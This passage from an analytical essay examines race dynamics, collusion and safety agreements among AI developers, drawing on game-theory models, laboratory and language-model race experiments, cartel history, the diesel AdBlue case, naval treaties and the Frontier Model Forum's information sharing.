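If the seller earned 7 from each customer, it could do even better and exclude the newcomer almost for free. It would have 21 at stake, enough to pay the other two customers 20 if the first refused, so refusing would not help the first customer either. The customers would lose 30 in total, although each made a reasonable decision when its turn came.

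If the customers had a binding pact to refuse separate offers, the seller would have to compensate all three, and the exclusion would cost more than it was worth. Warning is less helpful here than in a military conflict, because a customer who hears of the first contract concludes that resistance is pointless. The seller may therefore want to publicise it. If the contracts are secret, customers will demand full compensation when they expect the others to refuse, but will settle for very little when they expect the others to sign.

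In AI, the newcomer could be a developer that needs several large business customers or cloud companies to pay for its next training run. The same reasoning applies to a leading developer that wants to stop weaker ones from forming an alliance. If the alliance needs a minimum number of members, the leader can offer each developer a separate deal, such as access to its models, in return for staying out. The leader has to offer more to the first developers it approaches, and later ones may sign because they think the alliance has already failed.

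Segal and Whinston's result applies less well when a newcomer doesn't depend on the same few customers. An AI developer with patient investors can operate at a loss for years, and a state project may need no customers. Exclusion would be more effective against a developer that depends on a scarce input with few suppliers, such as advanced chips.

### Where the comparison with armies fails

Unlike an army that loses a tank, a developer that loses a model can restore it from another copy, and even if every copy is gone, its researchers still know how they built it. Sabotage therefore mostly causes delay, and an attacker that targets its rivals one at a time may find that the earlier ones have recovered before it finishes.

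Suppose an attacker can carry out one attack every two months, and each attack sets its target back by four months. With two rivals, the attacker can hit each one every four months and stop both from advancing. With three, each rival loses four months out of every six and still advances at a third of its normal speed. With five, each advances at 60%. Under the square law, a strong enough leader permanently removes each rival it beats, but in this example attacks only delay rivals, so the leader has to keep attacking, and every additional rival spreads its attacks more thinly.

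The attacker's own losses also differ. In Lanchester's equations, it loses units in proportion to the strength of whoever it fights, which is why the untouched C could beat A. In a covert cyberattack, the attacker may lose no computing power at all, so a bystander can't rely on finding it weakened. It can instead lose the use of its method, because once the victim discovers the attack and warns others, they can protect themselves against it. Shared warnings are more valuable here than in the military example because they can prevent the next attack without anyone having to join the fight.

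These conflict models also have no equivalent of theft. An attacker that copies a rival's AI model becomes stronger, while the victim keeps what it had. The copy can then spread to others, including rivals the attacker had hoped to stay ahead of.

The strengths of AI developers don't add up like those of armies. Two equally capable models don't combine into one that is twice as capable. Two developers can pool their chips for a larger training run, but only if they trust each other with their methods and agree on who controls the result. So a coalition may have more total computing power than the leading developer and still have a weaker best model.

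The comparison works better for hardware. Nobody can copy a datacentre, a power station or a chip factory, and replacing one can take years. Physical attacks could therefore remove a competitor for much longer than cyberattacks. But they would be much harder to hide and far more likely to draw the bystanders into the conflict.

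## Experiments with people and language models

In the models so far, each rival works out which choice gives the best result, or copies those who are doing well. Experiments test whether people behave this way by putting them in a race or a market, paying them according to the result and recording their choices. Some recent experiments use language models as the players.

### A race for a few pounds

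In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned Han and colleagues' race model into a game for pairs of strangers recruited online. Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe every round, at the same time as their rival. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more each round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

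The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group that had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. A loser faced no risk and kept what it had earned along the way.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions, that people facing a 90% maximum would play Safe more often than people facing 60%, and that attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often people played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict what they did in the race.

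The payoffs suggest a reason for the first null result. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, a player's average earnings would be:

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
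| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Constant Unsafe play is far worse when the maximum risk is 90% than when it is 60%, but a single Unsafe move is nearly as good at 90% as at 60%. It puts the player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize, at a risk of only 7% or 10%. If both players try it, they tie, and each ends up slightly worse off than if both had stayed Safe. Raising the maximum risk therefore does little to discourage the shortcut that matters most. A regulator whose penalties grew with the amount of unsafe work would likewise struggle to deter a small shortcut that could decide a race.

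Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after people did not behave as their original model predicted. This group played Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two groups in a simple comparison. But 69% of its members were South African, against 23% in the 60% group, and the researchers collected its data later. The difference was not statistically significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk attitude, so the evidence that the level of risk mattered is weak.

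### Following a rival, and falling behind

The other findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers had not registered them as predictions. They come from 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

People tended to play Unsafe after their rival had. Among participants who had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. This fits the retaliation in the repeated games above and resembles the copying common in laboratory prisoner's dilemmas. However, part of the pattern may have arisen because some pairs contained two people who were inclined to play Unsafe regardless of their rival's moves. When Fernández Domingos and Han used a model that gives each pair its own baseline, the odds ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

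The paper's title refers to a weaker result. When both players had just played Safe, each step a participant was ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, so those who were behind took more risk. This was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for each person's first move, and not significant when it didn't (*p* = 0.113). After playing Unsafe themselves, participants who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again.

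A real effect of falling behind could be hard to see in these data. Unsafe moves carry a player forward, so the players in front include many who like playing Unsafe, and their habits may mask any caution that comes from having a lead. An experimenter could separate the effect of position from these habits by giving randomly chosen players a head start. Without such a test, the experiment offers only modest support for the concern, based on Stafford and colleagues' model, that a laggard will gamble.

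Payoffs alone explain little of what people did. In Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, when players strongly favour whatever earns more, Unsafe play is very common up to a maximum risk of about 60% and almost disappears above that. Participants' choices showed no such drop, and a version of the model in which players favour higher payoffs only weakly and behave more randomly fits better.

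The small stakes limit what these results can show about developers. Bonuses could not exceed £5, including the money from the gamble, and a player who lost everything in the race still received a fixed £2. The rivals were anonymous, could not talk and had no reputation to protect. They also saw each other's last move, progress and accumulated risk after every round, so the experiment leaves out delays in detecting what a rival has done. If people match a rival's Unsafe moves even under these conditions, the tendency is probably not limited to executives or generals, but the game cannot show how strong it is in the industry.

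The risk also fell entirely on the player who took it. A winner's setback did not hurt the rival, and there were no customers or bystanders to harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the shared danger gives two firms a reason to pace together, but the experiment had no such danger. Because losing was safe, a player facing an Unsafe rival in the 90% group could do well by deliberately staying half a step behind and letting the rival face the setback. That strategy would not protect against an AI disaster that harmed everyone.

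### Language models in the same race

The follow-up *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the race with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them small and cheap. In each race, copies of the same model played all the companies. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices for the five models with a full breakdown by risk. The figures for people exclude the first round.

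| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 played Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. That is close to the best that two players can jointly do, but a model playing against its own copy has an advantage that rival companies lack, because both sides tend to reason in the same way.

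GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate of 54% is close to the human 56%, but Pham and colleagues found that the rival's previous move, which best predicted people's choices, barely predicted the model's. They also sorted the first five rounds of play into 11 common patterns. The human participants showed all 11, while every Claude Opus 5 race fell into one of two. Researchers who replaced people with copies of one model would therefore miss most of the variety in how people race, including the unusual players who might disrupt an agreement.

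The instructions given to the models mattered more than the rules of the game. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured attitudes to risk had made almost no difference. The comparison is uneven, because people's attitudes were only measured beforehand, while the models were instructed through the description. Still, if developers or governments ever let AI systems advise on a race, the wording of the request could matter more than the choice of model.

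Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race and 17% of those that asked for an expected payoff. The human participants had to pass a comprehension test before playing. The seven models may have understood the race much better than Qwen did, but we can't tell from their moves alone.

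### Three to five companies

The follow-up also provides the only races here with more than two companies. Pham and colleagues ran them with the two OpenAI models:

| Companies | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of rivals for either language model. This is only weak evidence against the race models, in which extra rivals usually make things worse, because there were just ten races for each combination of language model, group size and risk level, and group size also changed the payoffs. The companies shared a market of fixed size, while Safe play always cost 1. If everyone played Safe, each of two companies would earn 1 per round, each of four would earn nothing and each of five would lose 0.2. An increase in Unsafe play could therefore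 have come from the lower reward for safety rather than from having more rivals.

GPT-5-nano's choices varied with its position in the race, while GPT-5.4-nano's varied little. Without any description of the executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When told to take risks, it played Unsafe more often as a leader (63%) than in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that frequent Unsafe play was putting companies in the lead, the same problem that complicates the human results.

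### Two sellers and four

None of these races let the players talk to each other or make an agreement, but some of the laboratory markets that economists have run for decades do. In a market experiment, a few students act as firms and face the same temptation to cheat as the cartel members above.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, compared markets of two, three, four and five sellers who chose how much to produce, using the Nash equilibrium as the benchmark. If all the sellers produce less, the price rises and they all profit. In a textbook market with a straight-line demand curve, two sellers at the equilibrium produce a third more than a cartel would, and four produce 60% more. Huck and colleagues found some collusion between two sellers, who tended to produce less than the equilibrium amount. Three sellers produced about the equilibrium amount, while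 four or five never colluded and usually produced that amount or more.

Oechssler, Roomets and Roth later tested whether four sellers needed more time to learn to cooperate. They ran markets for 1,200 periods instead of the usual few dozen. Pairs of sellers became more collusive over time, but no group of four became permanently collusive, and the average output of these groups stayed above the equilibrium throughout.

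Most participants in such experiments are students, so the results may not apply to experienced managers. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes a study by Waichman and colleagues that included managers. Without communication, pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant among the managers.

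The results suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI might coordinate without an agreement, while the six developers in the October ranking probably would not. This inference needs care because sellers in these markets played dozens of rounds with steady profits and no final prize. Their situation resembles the long race in Han and colleagues' model more than a short race for a decisive lead.

### What talking adds

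Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, studied what happens when sellers can talk. They had 168 students play in markets of two, four, six or eight firms. Each firm set a price between 0 and 100, and production cost nothing. The firm with the lowest price served all 300 customers, and tied firms split them equally. In some phases, the firms could exchange non-binding typed messages for one minute before setting prices. Each phase lasted at least 20 periods, after which there was a five-in-six chance of another period.

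Talking raised profits in markets of every size, though larger groups still found it harder to collude than smaller ones. The gain was largest in medium-sized groups. Two firms can often keep prices up without talking, so talking adds less, while firms in a large group are still strongly tempted to undercut each other after they talk. Fonseca and Normann found that firms used the messages to agree on a common pricing scheme and to deal with conflicts.

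By the cartel condition above, eight firms can sustain a high price only if the discount factor is at least 0.875. In this experiment the chance of another period serves as the discount factor, and it was 0.833. In theory each firm should have cheated and expected the others to cheat too, but talking still raised profits, even though no one could enforce the promises. People may dislike breaking their word, and the money may have been too little to overcome that dislike. Average pay was £13.71 for an hour's work, and it is unclear how much of the effect would remain if the reward for cheating were worth billions.

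Fonseca and Normann found that firms in four-firm markets also kept colluding after the experimenters stopped them from exchanging messages. In Huck and colleagues' experiments, sellers in markets of that size never colluded without communicating. A short period of contact could therefore help AI developers set a pattern of collusion that lasts after the talks end, and banning further contact may not restore competition.

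*Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) reports a later experiment in which markets of two firms colluded without talking more easily than larger markets did. This matters for detecting cartels, because two firms have less reason to form one. By the same reasoning, two leading AI developers might slow down together without leaving a record of negotiation, while five or six would probably have to talk.

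*How communication makes the difference between a cartel and tacit collusion*, a laboratory study summarised by the Berlin School of Economics, found that explicit communication led to a joint price rise and indirect communication did not. An executive who writes publicly that the industry should slow down may therefore achieve less than one who proposes terms directly to rivals.

The main weakness of these markets as a guide to a slowdown is that everyone saw every firm's price at the end of each period. A firm that cheated was sure to be caught and could gain for at most one period before the others responded. Developers can't see each other's training runs like this. Fonseca and Normann's experiment therefore supports the claim that talking helps rivals choose a common course and stick to it when breaches are obvious, but it gives no reason to expect the same when a breach can stay hidden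 for months.

### Simulated races between states and companies

Role-playing games include much of what laboratory experiments leave out, such as governments, espionage, negotiation and the use of force, but researchers have much less control over them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the race to transformative AI. The sessions ran between September 2020 and July 2024 and totaled almost 200 hours of play. Participants played four or more actors, such as the US and Chinese governments and companies like Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent.

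Cooperation was difficult, and governments usually brought it about by taking control of their companies or forming partnerships with them. Nationalisation was easier for players representing China, and partnerships were easier for those representing the US. Even after agreeing to slow down and concentrate on safety, players struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Company teams stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it a low priority in private. The summary by Gruetzemacher and colleagues describes these frequencies with words like "often" and "usually", so it doesn't provide a rate of cooperation to compare with the laboratory results.

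Several outcomes differed from the assumptions of the simpler models. Companies generally sided with their own governments, so a race among many actors tended to become one between two blocs. Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so there were several winners. In other games, the losing bloc used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system, which is broadly consistent with the theory of preventive sabotage. Theft of models or the methods behind them was one of the most common events.

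The evidence for these patterns is what three senior facilitators remembered about the games when an independent interviewer questioned them. They had watched an unusual number of simulated races, but people remember dramatic sessions better than dull ones. The game is used for research but also to make participants aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Its rules put players in race-like conditions from the start, so it can't show that a race would arise without those conditions. Players who know that the subject is a dangerous race may also act out the story they expect. The facilitators noticed that later participants knew more about AI risk when they arrived. They also found that Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other, which raises doubts about how well anyone plays the leader of a foreign government.

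Facilitated games are more useful for finding possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. A player who steals a model or breaks a pact shows that the move is available and that a thoughtful person might try it, which designers of real agreements should know. The facilitators say the games made them more worried about a war over AI. They also came to see an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to a good outcome. This is their own judgement, as the games did not compare sessions with and without such a guarantee. A controlled experiment could test the idea by letting a leader promise to spare the rivals it overtakes, which none of the laboratory studies above allows.

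## The record of cartels and arms-control agreements

Cartel members and governments have had to keep agreements for years, usually without a court to enforce them and with far more at stake than the few pounds players risk in a laboratory market. Their record shows which of the dangers in the models actually ended agreements.

### How long cartels last

Economists have measured the lifespans of several hundred cartels. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, surveyed the earlier studies, and Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, added 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The table gives durations in years:

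| International cartels | Number | Average duration | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1819–1964 | 23 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 1920–1939, ended before the Second World War | 28 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1888–1984 | 54 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Prosecuted in the 1990s | 42 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Convicted since 1990 | 81 | 8.1 | 5.8 |

Cartels varied widely in how long they lasted. In the largest sample, the median was seven years. Just under a tenth of those cartels lasted two years or less, and a third of those that survived five years also survived ten.

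These figures probably overstate how well cartels do. The two recent samples contain only cartels that the authorities caught, and a conspiracy that collapses within months may never attract their attention. On the other hand, investigators date a cartel from the first meeting they can prove, which can make it look shorter-lived than it was. More importantly, the samples leave out rivals who wanted an agreement and never reached one. They therefore indicate how long a working cartel tends to last, but provide little evidence of how likely a given group of rivals is to form one.

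The same gap affects what they can show about the number of members. In theory, each extra member makes a cartel harder to sustain, and in laboratory markets with four or more sellers, the sellers rarely colluded without talking to each other. Yet Levenstein and Suslow found that the number of members, which averaged 7.4 and ranged from two to 35, had no effect on the risk of breakup. Perhaps large groups that would have failed never formed. Many of the large cartels also relied on a trade association to organise them, which made collapse less likely but left records that prosecutors could use.

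### Why they end

Almost 80% of the 81 cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied ended when antitrust authorities stepped in. About a sixth broke up before that, and the study attributes only six breakups to cheating.

However, members often defected by going to the authorities. Both the US and the EU offer leniency to the first member that confesses, so a company that has stopped profiting from a cartel can leave it and escape punishment by confessing first. The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over a vitamins cartel, told the European Commission about another in methionine, an animal-feed additive. That cartel had largely stopped working because Monsanto, a large and growing producer, refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc didn't mention a third cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

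Studies of older cartels, many of them legal, give a better idea of how cartels end without prosecution. In Levenstein and Suslow's detailed case studies of 19 industries, new competitors ended just over a third of the cartels. Bargaining problems, such as disputes over each member's share, ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than a tenth. In broader surveys, which don't separate cheating from disagreement, the two together ended between 24% and 59% of cartels.

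The vitamin B6 cartel shows how quickly outsiders can undo an agreement. Chinese producers outside the cartel increased their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. By the first half of 1994 the members had concluded that their agreement was no longer viable, and they ended it.

Most of the formal models above are mainly about secret cheating. The cartel record suggests that outsiders and quarrels over shares deserve at least as much attention. Cheating may still be a major problem, though, because industries where it is easy may seldom produce a cartel that lasts long enough to study.

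### How members watch each other

Four-fifths of the convicted cartels exchanged data on sales, production or prices to check that members were keeping to the agreement. Some used public information. Hoffmann-La Roche, the leading producer of vitamin B2, watched Japanese export statistics, because only one other member made the vitamin in Japan. Makers of insulated pipes had their auditors certify each company's yearly sales and then swapped the certificates.

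European paperboard makers hired a Zurich company, Fides, to pool their data. Most of them sent it regular reports on orders, output, sales and capacity, and Fides sent back combined totals that were supposed to be anonymous. Each producer could then compare its own sales with the whole market without showing its figures to its rivals.

Cartels also tried to reduce the amount of monitoring they needed. Four-fifths assigned territories or customers to particular members, so a sale outside a member's allocation was itself evidence of a breach. One-third had rules for compensation. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer well over its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from producers that were under theirs. This removed much of the gain from overselling, and members did not have to argue about whether it had been deliberate.

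Actual retaliation was much rarer, occurring in 19% of the cartels. Cartels that punished members were more likely to collapse on their own, while those with compensation rules were less likely to. Levenstein and Suslow think punishment often reflects a deeper disagreement about prices or shares, so it may be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause. Most lasting cartels put up with a little cheating and kept meeting, whereas in many of the models the threat to race forever after any breach holds agreements together. Members of all 81 cartels met face to face.

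As the theory predicts, cartels depended on patience, in particular that of their financially weakest member. A cartel was more likely to break up when one of its companies earned too little to cover its interest payments. General interest rates had no measurable effect in this sample. For AI developers, this suggests that the party to watch in a slowdown is the one shortest of money, since a company that must impress investors within months will give little weight to benefits that arrive years later.

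### The carmakers who agreed not to outdo each other

Cartels usually concern price and output, but Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, colluded over how well their diesel cars cleaned their exhaust. DieselNet describes the decision against them as the first EU cartel ruling based solely on a restriction of technical development. The case is the closest industrial parallel to rivals agreeing on how much safety effort to make.

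The talks had a legitimate purpose. In 2007, EU law had set minimum standards for nitrogen oxides, which are harmful gases in diesel exhaust. Manufacturers could meet them with selective catalytic reduction, which injects a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to break the gases down. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*, the carmakers held regular technical meetings to develop such systems. European competition law often permits rivals to cooperate in this way.

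Removing more nitrogen oxide from a car's exhaust uses more AdBlue, so the car needs either a larger tank, which takes up space, or more frequent refills, which annoy its owner. Tank size and the distance between refills therefore limit how much more nitrogen oxide a car can remove than the law requires.

According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), the carmakers coordinated their AdBlue tank sizes and refill distances from June 2009 to October 2014, and exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption. Anyone who knew these figures for a rival could estimate how much exhaust cleaning it planned. Each carmaker then had less reason to build a much cleaner car, because it no longer had to fear that a competitor would bring one out. The companies didn't need to agree on a common emissions target to have this effect.

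The Commission inspected the companies in 2017 and brought charges in April 2019. It also accused them of colluding over particle filters for petrol cars, but dropped that charge because the evidence was insufficient, according to Ashurst, a law firm. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million, as Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding* (2021) reports. Daimler had revealed the cartel and paid nothing, avoiding a fine of €727 million according to Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech*. (The case was separate from the scandal over Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests.)

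It is unclear how much the collusion changed the cars. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* maintains that the company always built tanks well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission recognised this. BMW has an obvious interest in saying so. The Commission ruled against the conduct because it was by its nature capable of restricting competition, so the case doesn't provide an estimate of the extra pollution.

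On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department also sent the carmakers a letter listing eight kinds of joint work that it saw no reason to investigate further. They could:

- develop a shared software platform for dosing AdBlue
- focus their joint work on liquid systems
- standardise the filler neck of the tank
- write joint minimum requirements for parts
- discuss quality standards for AdBlue
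- discuss how to warn drivers that the tank was running low
- discuss the supply network, if they shared data on demand only as anonymous totals
- prepare a common position on future emissions laws, if they didn't use it to coordinate their conduct in the market

The letter gives reasons for each, and several depend on whether a company could still do better than its partners. The joint requirements for parts were acceptable because they set a minimum and every carmaker could demand more. The software platform was acceptable because each company programmed it separately for its own models, and nothing suggested that it made the systems less effective. The letter gives the department's views and is not a formal decision, but it offers a usable distinction between agreeing on a minimum standard and agreeing on a maximum.

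AI developers could also turn a minimum safety standard into a ceiling without intending to. Suppose several of them agree on a minimum set of tests for dangerous capabilities, which leaves each free to test more. If they then compare how many weeks of testing each has planned for its next release, they may all settle on the minimum, because none has to worry about looking careless beside a rival. A joint slowdown is harder to classify because it sets a ceiling on capability in order to leave more room for safety work. This distinction doesn't settle how competition law would treat such an agreement.

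### Why inspection can prevent an agreement

Rival states seldom agree to build fewer weapons, though doing so could save them a great deal of money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this mainly to monitoring. A state won't limit its weapons unless it can check that its rival is doing the same. But inspections thorough enough to confirm compliance may also reveal where the rival's forces are, how they work and how to destroy them.

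An agreement is therefore possible only if the least inspection that would reassure one side is no more than the other can safely allow. Otherwise, no level of inspection is acceptable to both, even if both would prefer to have fewer weapons. Greater openness does not help in that situation, because it makes cheating harder but also makes a surprise attack easier.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They estimate that these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Three cases can't rule out other explanations, such as simple hostility, but they include both agreements and failures.

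In the Cold War, the US and the Soviet Union managed to verify limits on one class of weapon without revealing much that would help an attacker. Their interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side could use satellites to count the other's silos and the missile submarines it was building. The photographs were of little use to an attacker because both sides already had satellites and knew where the silos were, and submarines were hard to find once at sea. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them, and no inspector had to enter either country.

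But the governments had limited only what they could count. Satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Both sides then put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed within the limit.

Under the ceasefire terms it accepted in 1991, Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and let United Nations inspectors confirm that it had done so. It secretly destroyed much of its stock that year and kept poor records, so the inspectors could not tell what remained. To find out, they needed access to the security services suspected of hiding weapons. Those services also protected Saddam Hussein, who had reason to think that foreign governments would use what the inspectors learned to kill or overthrow him.

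Saddam Hussein had reason to fear the inspections. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. In December 1998, after the inspectors had left, American and British aircraft bombed sites that included the headquarters of his security services. Iraq had blocked inspections to protect the regime, and other governments took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The US invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles. Iraq had largely complied, but couldn't prove it without exposing itself further.

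### Five navies

The interwar naval treaties are the best-known attempt by more than two rivals to share a limit. After the First World War, the US, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new fleets. At Washington in 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to cap each navy's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers:

| Country | Limit (tons) |
|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 |
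| Japan | 315,000 |
| France | 175,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 |

The signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty scrapped ships, cancelled others and, with a few exceptions, stopped building new battleships for ten years. Monitoring was easy by the standards of arms control because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign observers could watch. The signatories also promised to notify each other when they began building replacements. Knowing that a battleship was under construction did not help a rival sink it.

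Dividing the total was harder. Japan wanted 70% of the American limit and settled for 60%. In return, the US and Britain promised not to build new fortified bases across much of the western Pacific, which made Japan safer in its own waters than the ratio alone would have. American codebreakers had also read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so American negotiators knew Japan would accept 60% if they held out. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio from the start.

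The limit on battleships held into the 1930s, but the navies kept competing where the treaty set no limit. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each but not their number, and all five navies built ships up to that size. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on cruiser totals. The US, Britain and Japan agreed on them in London in 1930, but France and Italy rejected the same limits because Italy demanded equality with France, which France refused. The other three therefore added an escape clause that allowed any of them to build more if construction by a country outside the agreement threatened its security.

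The Washington naval treaty had a weakness that a treaty between two rivals wouldn't have, because each navy measured itself against a different set of opponents. Germany, which had not signed the treaty, began a small but powerful armoured ship in 1929. France answered with a new battlecruiser, Italy responded with two battleships, and France then built larger battleships of its own. Britain had to be ready for Germany and Italy in Europe and for Japan in Asia, so a fleet that looked adequate to London looked excessive to a country facing only part of that threat. In 1935 Britain made a separate deal with Germany, without French consent, that let the German surface fleet grow to 35% of Britain's. The deal made sense for Britain alone, but it released Germany from limits that France had relied on.

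Some signatories cheated; several Italian cruisers, for instance, were well over the 10,000-ton limit. But the system ended mainly through open withdrawal. Japan demanded equality, didn't get it, and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. Construction by outsiders and disputes over shares, two of the main problems in the history of cartels, did more damage than secret breaches.

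Conditions also favoured the treaties for most of their life. Governments were short of money after the war and again in the Depression, and some would have built less even without them. It is therefore hard to say how much restraint the treaties added in the 1920s, or how much of their later collapse was due to their design rather than to governments that had begun planning for war.

### Where AI differs

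The small number of rivals seems to favour a pact. Two companies lead, and even a pact of all six developers in the October ranking would have fewer members than the average convicted cartel. But a pact between only the two leaders would face the same problem with outsiders that the vitamin producers and the navies had.

A more serious difference is that AI changes faster. Two-fifths of the convicted cartels sold chemicals, and many of the others sold goods such as steel and paper, whose makers could divide a familiar market and leave the division in place for years. Naval planners could assume that a ton of battleship would be worth roughly as much in 1930 as in 1922. A limit on the computing power used in training would become outdated much sooner, because better methods let developers get more capability from the same chips. The members would have to keep revising the limit and negotiate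 each time over who gives up most.

AI models are easy to copy, which makes the trade-off between transparency and security worse. Someone with full access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could take the entire product, which a visitor to a shipyard could not do with a battleship. Even a look at the training methods might help a rival catch up. Datacentres are more like battleships because they are large, slow to build and visible from above. But counting chips doesn't reveal what they are doing, much as counting launchers didn't reveal the number of warheads. Work on verification would need to establish whether technical tools could show that a developer is complying without exposing its secrets.

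Duration is also a poor measure of success when an agreement affects people who had no part in it. The carmakers' arrangement lasted more than five years, about average for a cartel, but the public would have been better off if it had failed at once. An agreed slowdown in AI development that gave safety research time to catch up could benefit the public for as long as it held. Customers of a price cartel can at least see what they are paying, but people living beside a busy road couldn't tell that diesel exhaust might have been cleaner. The public would find it just as hard to tell whether AI developers had agreed to hold back dangerous capabilities or to do less testing.

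## What rival AI developers share with one another

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. The leading American AI developers use it mainly to exchange information about attacks and dangerous abilities, whereas the paperboard makers paid their own intermediary, Fides, to pool their figures on orders and sales. Outside the Forum, developers also learn about each other through joint tests, early access to models and reports on accidents.

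### The Frontier Model Forum

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee in June that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). xAI is the most obvious American absentee, and no Chinese developer belongs. A warning sent to every member would not reach half of the six developers in the October ranking.

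All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary, restricted to members and limited to key risks to national security and public safety. The agreement covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards)
- threats to models, such as who is trying to break into them and how
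- "capabilities of concern", such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously

The first exchanges the Forum described were modest. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published threat reports, the Forum made sure researchers at the other companies knew about them. This saved time, but the two companies were already making the information public.

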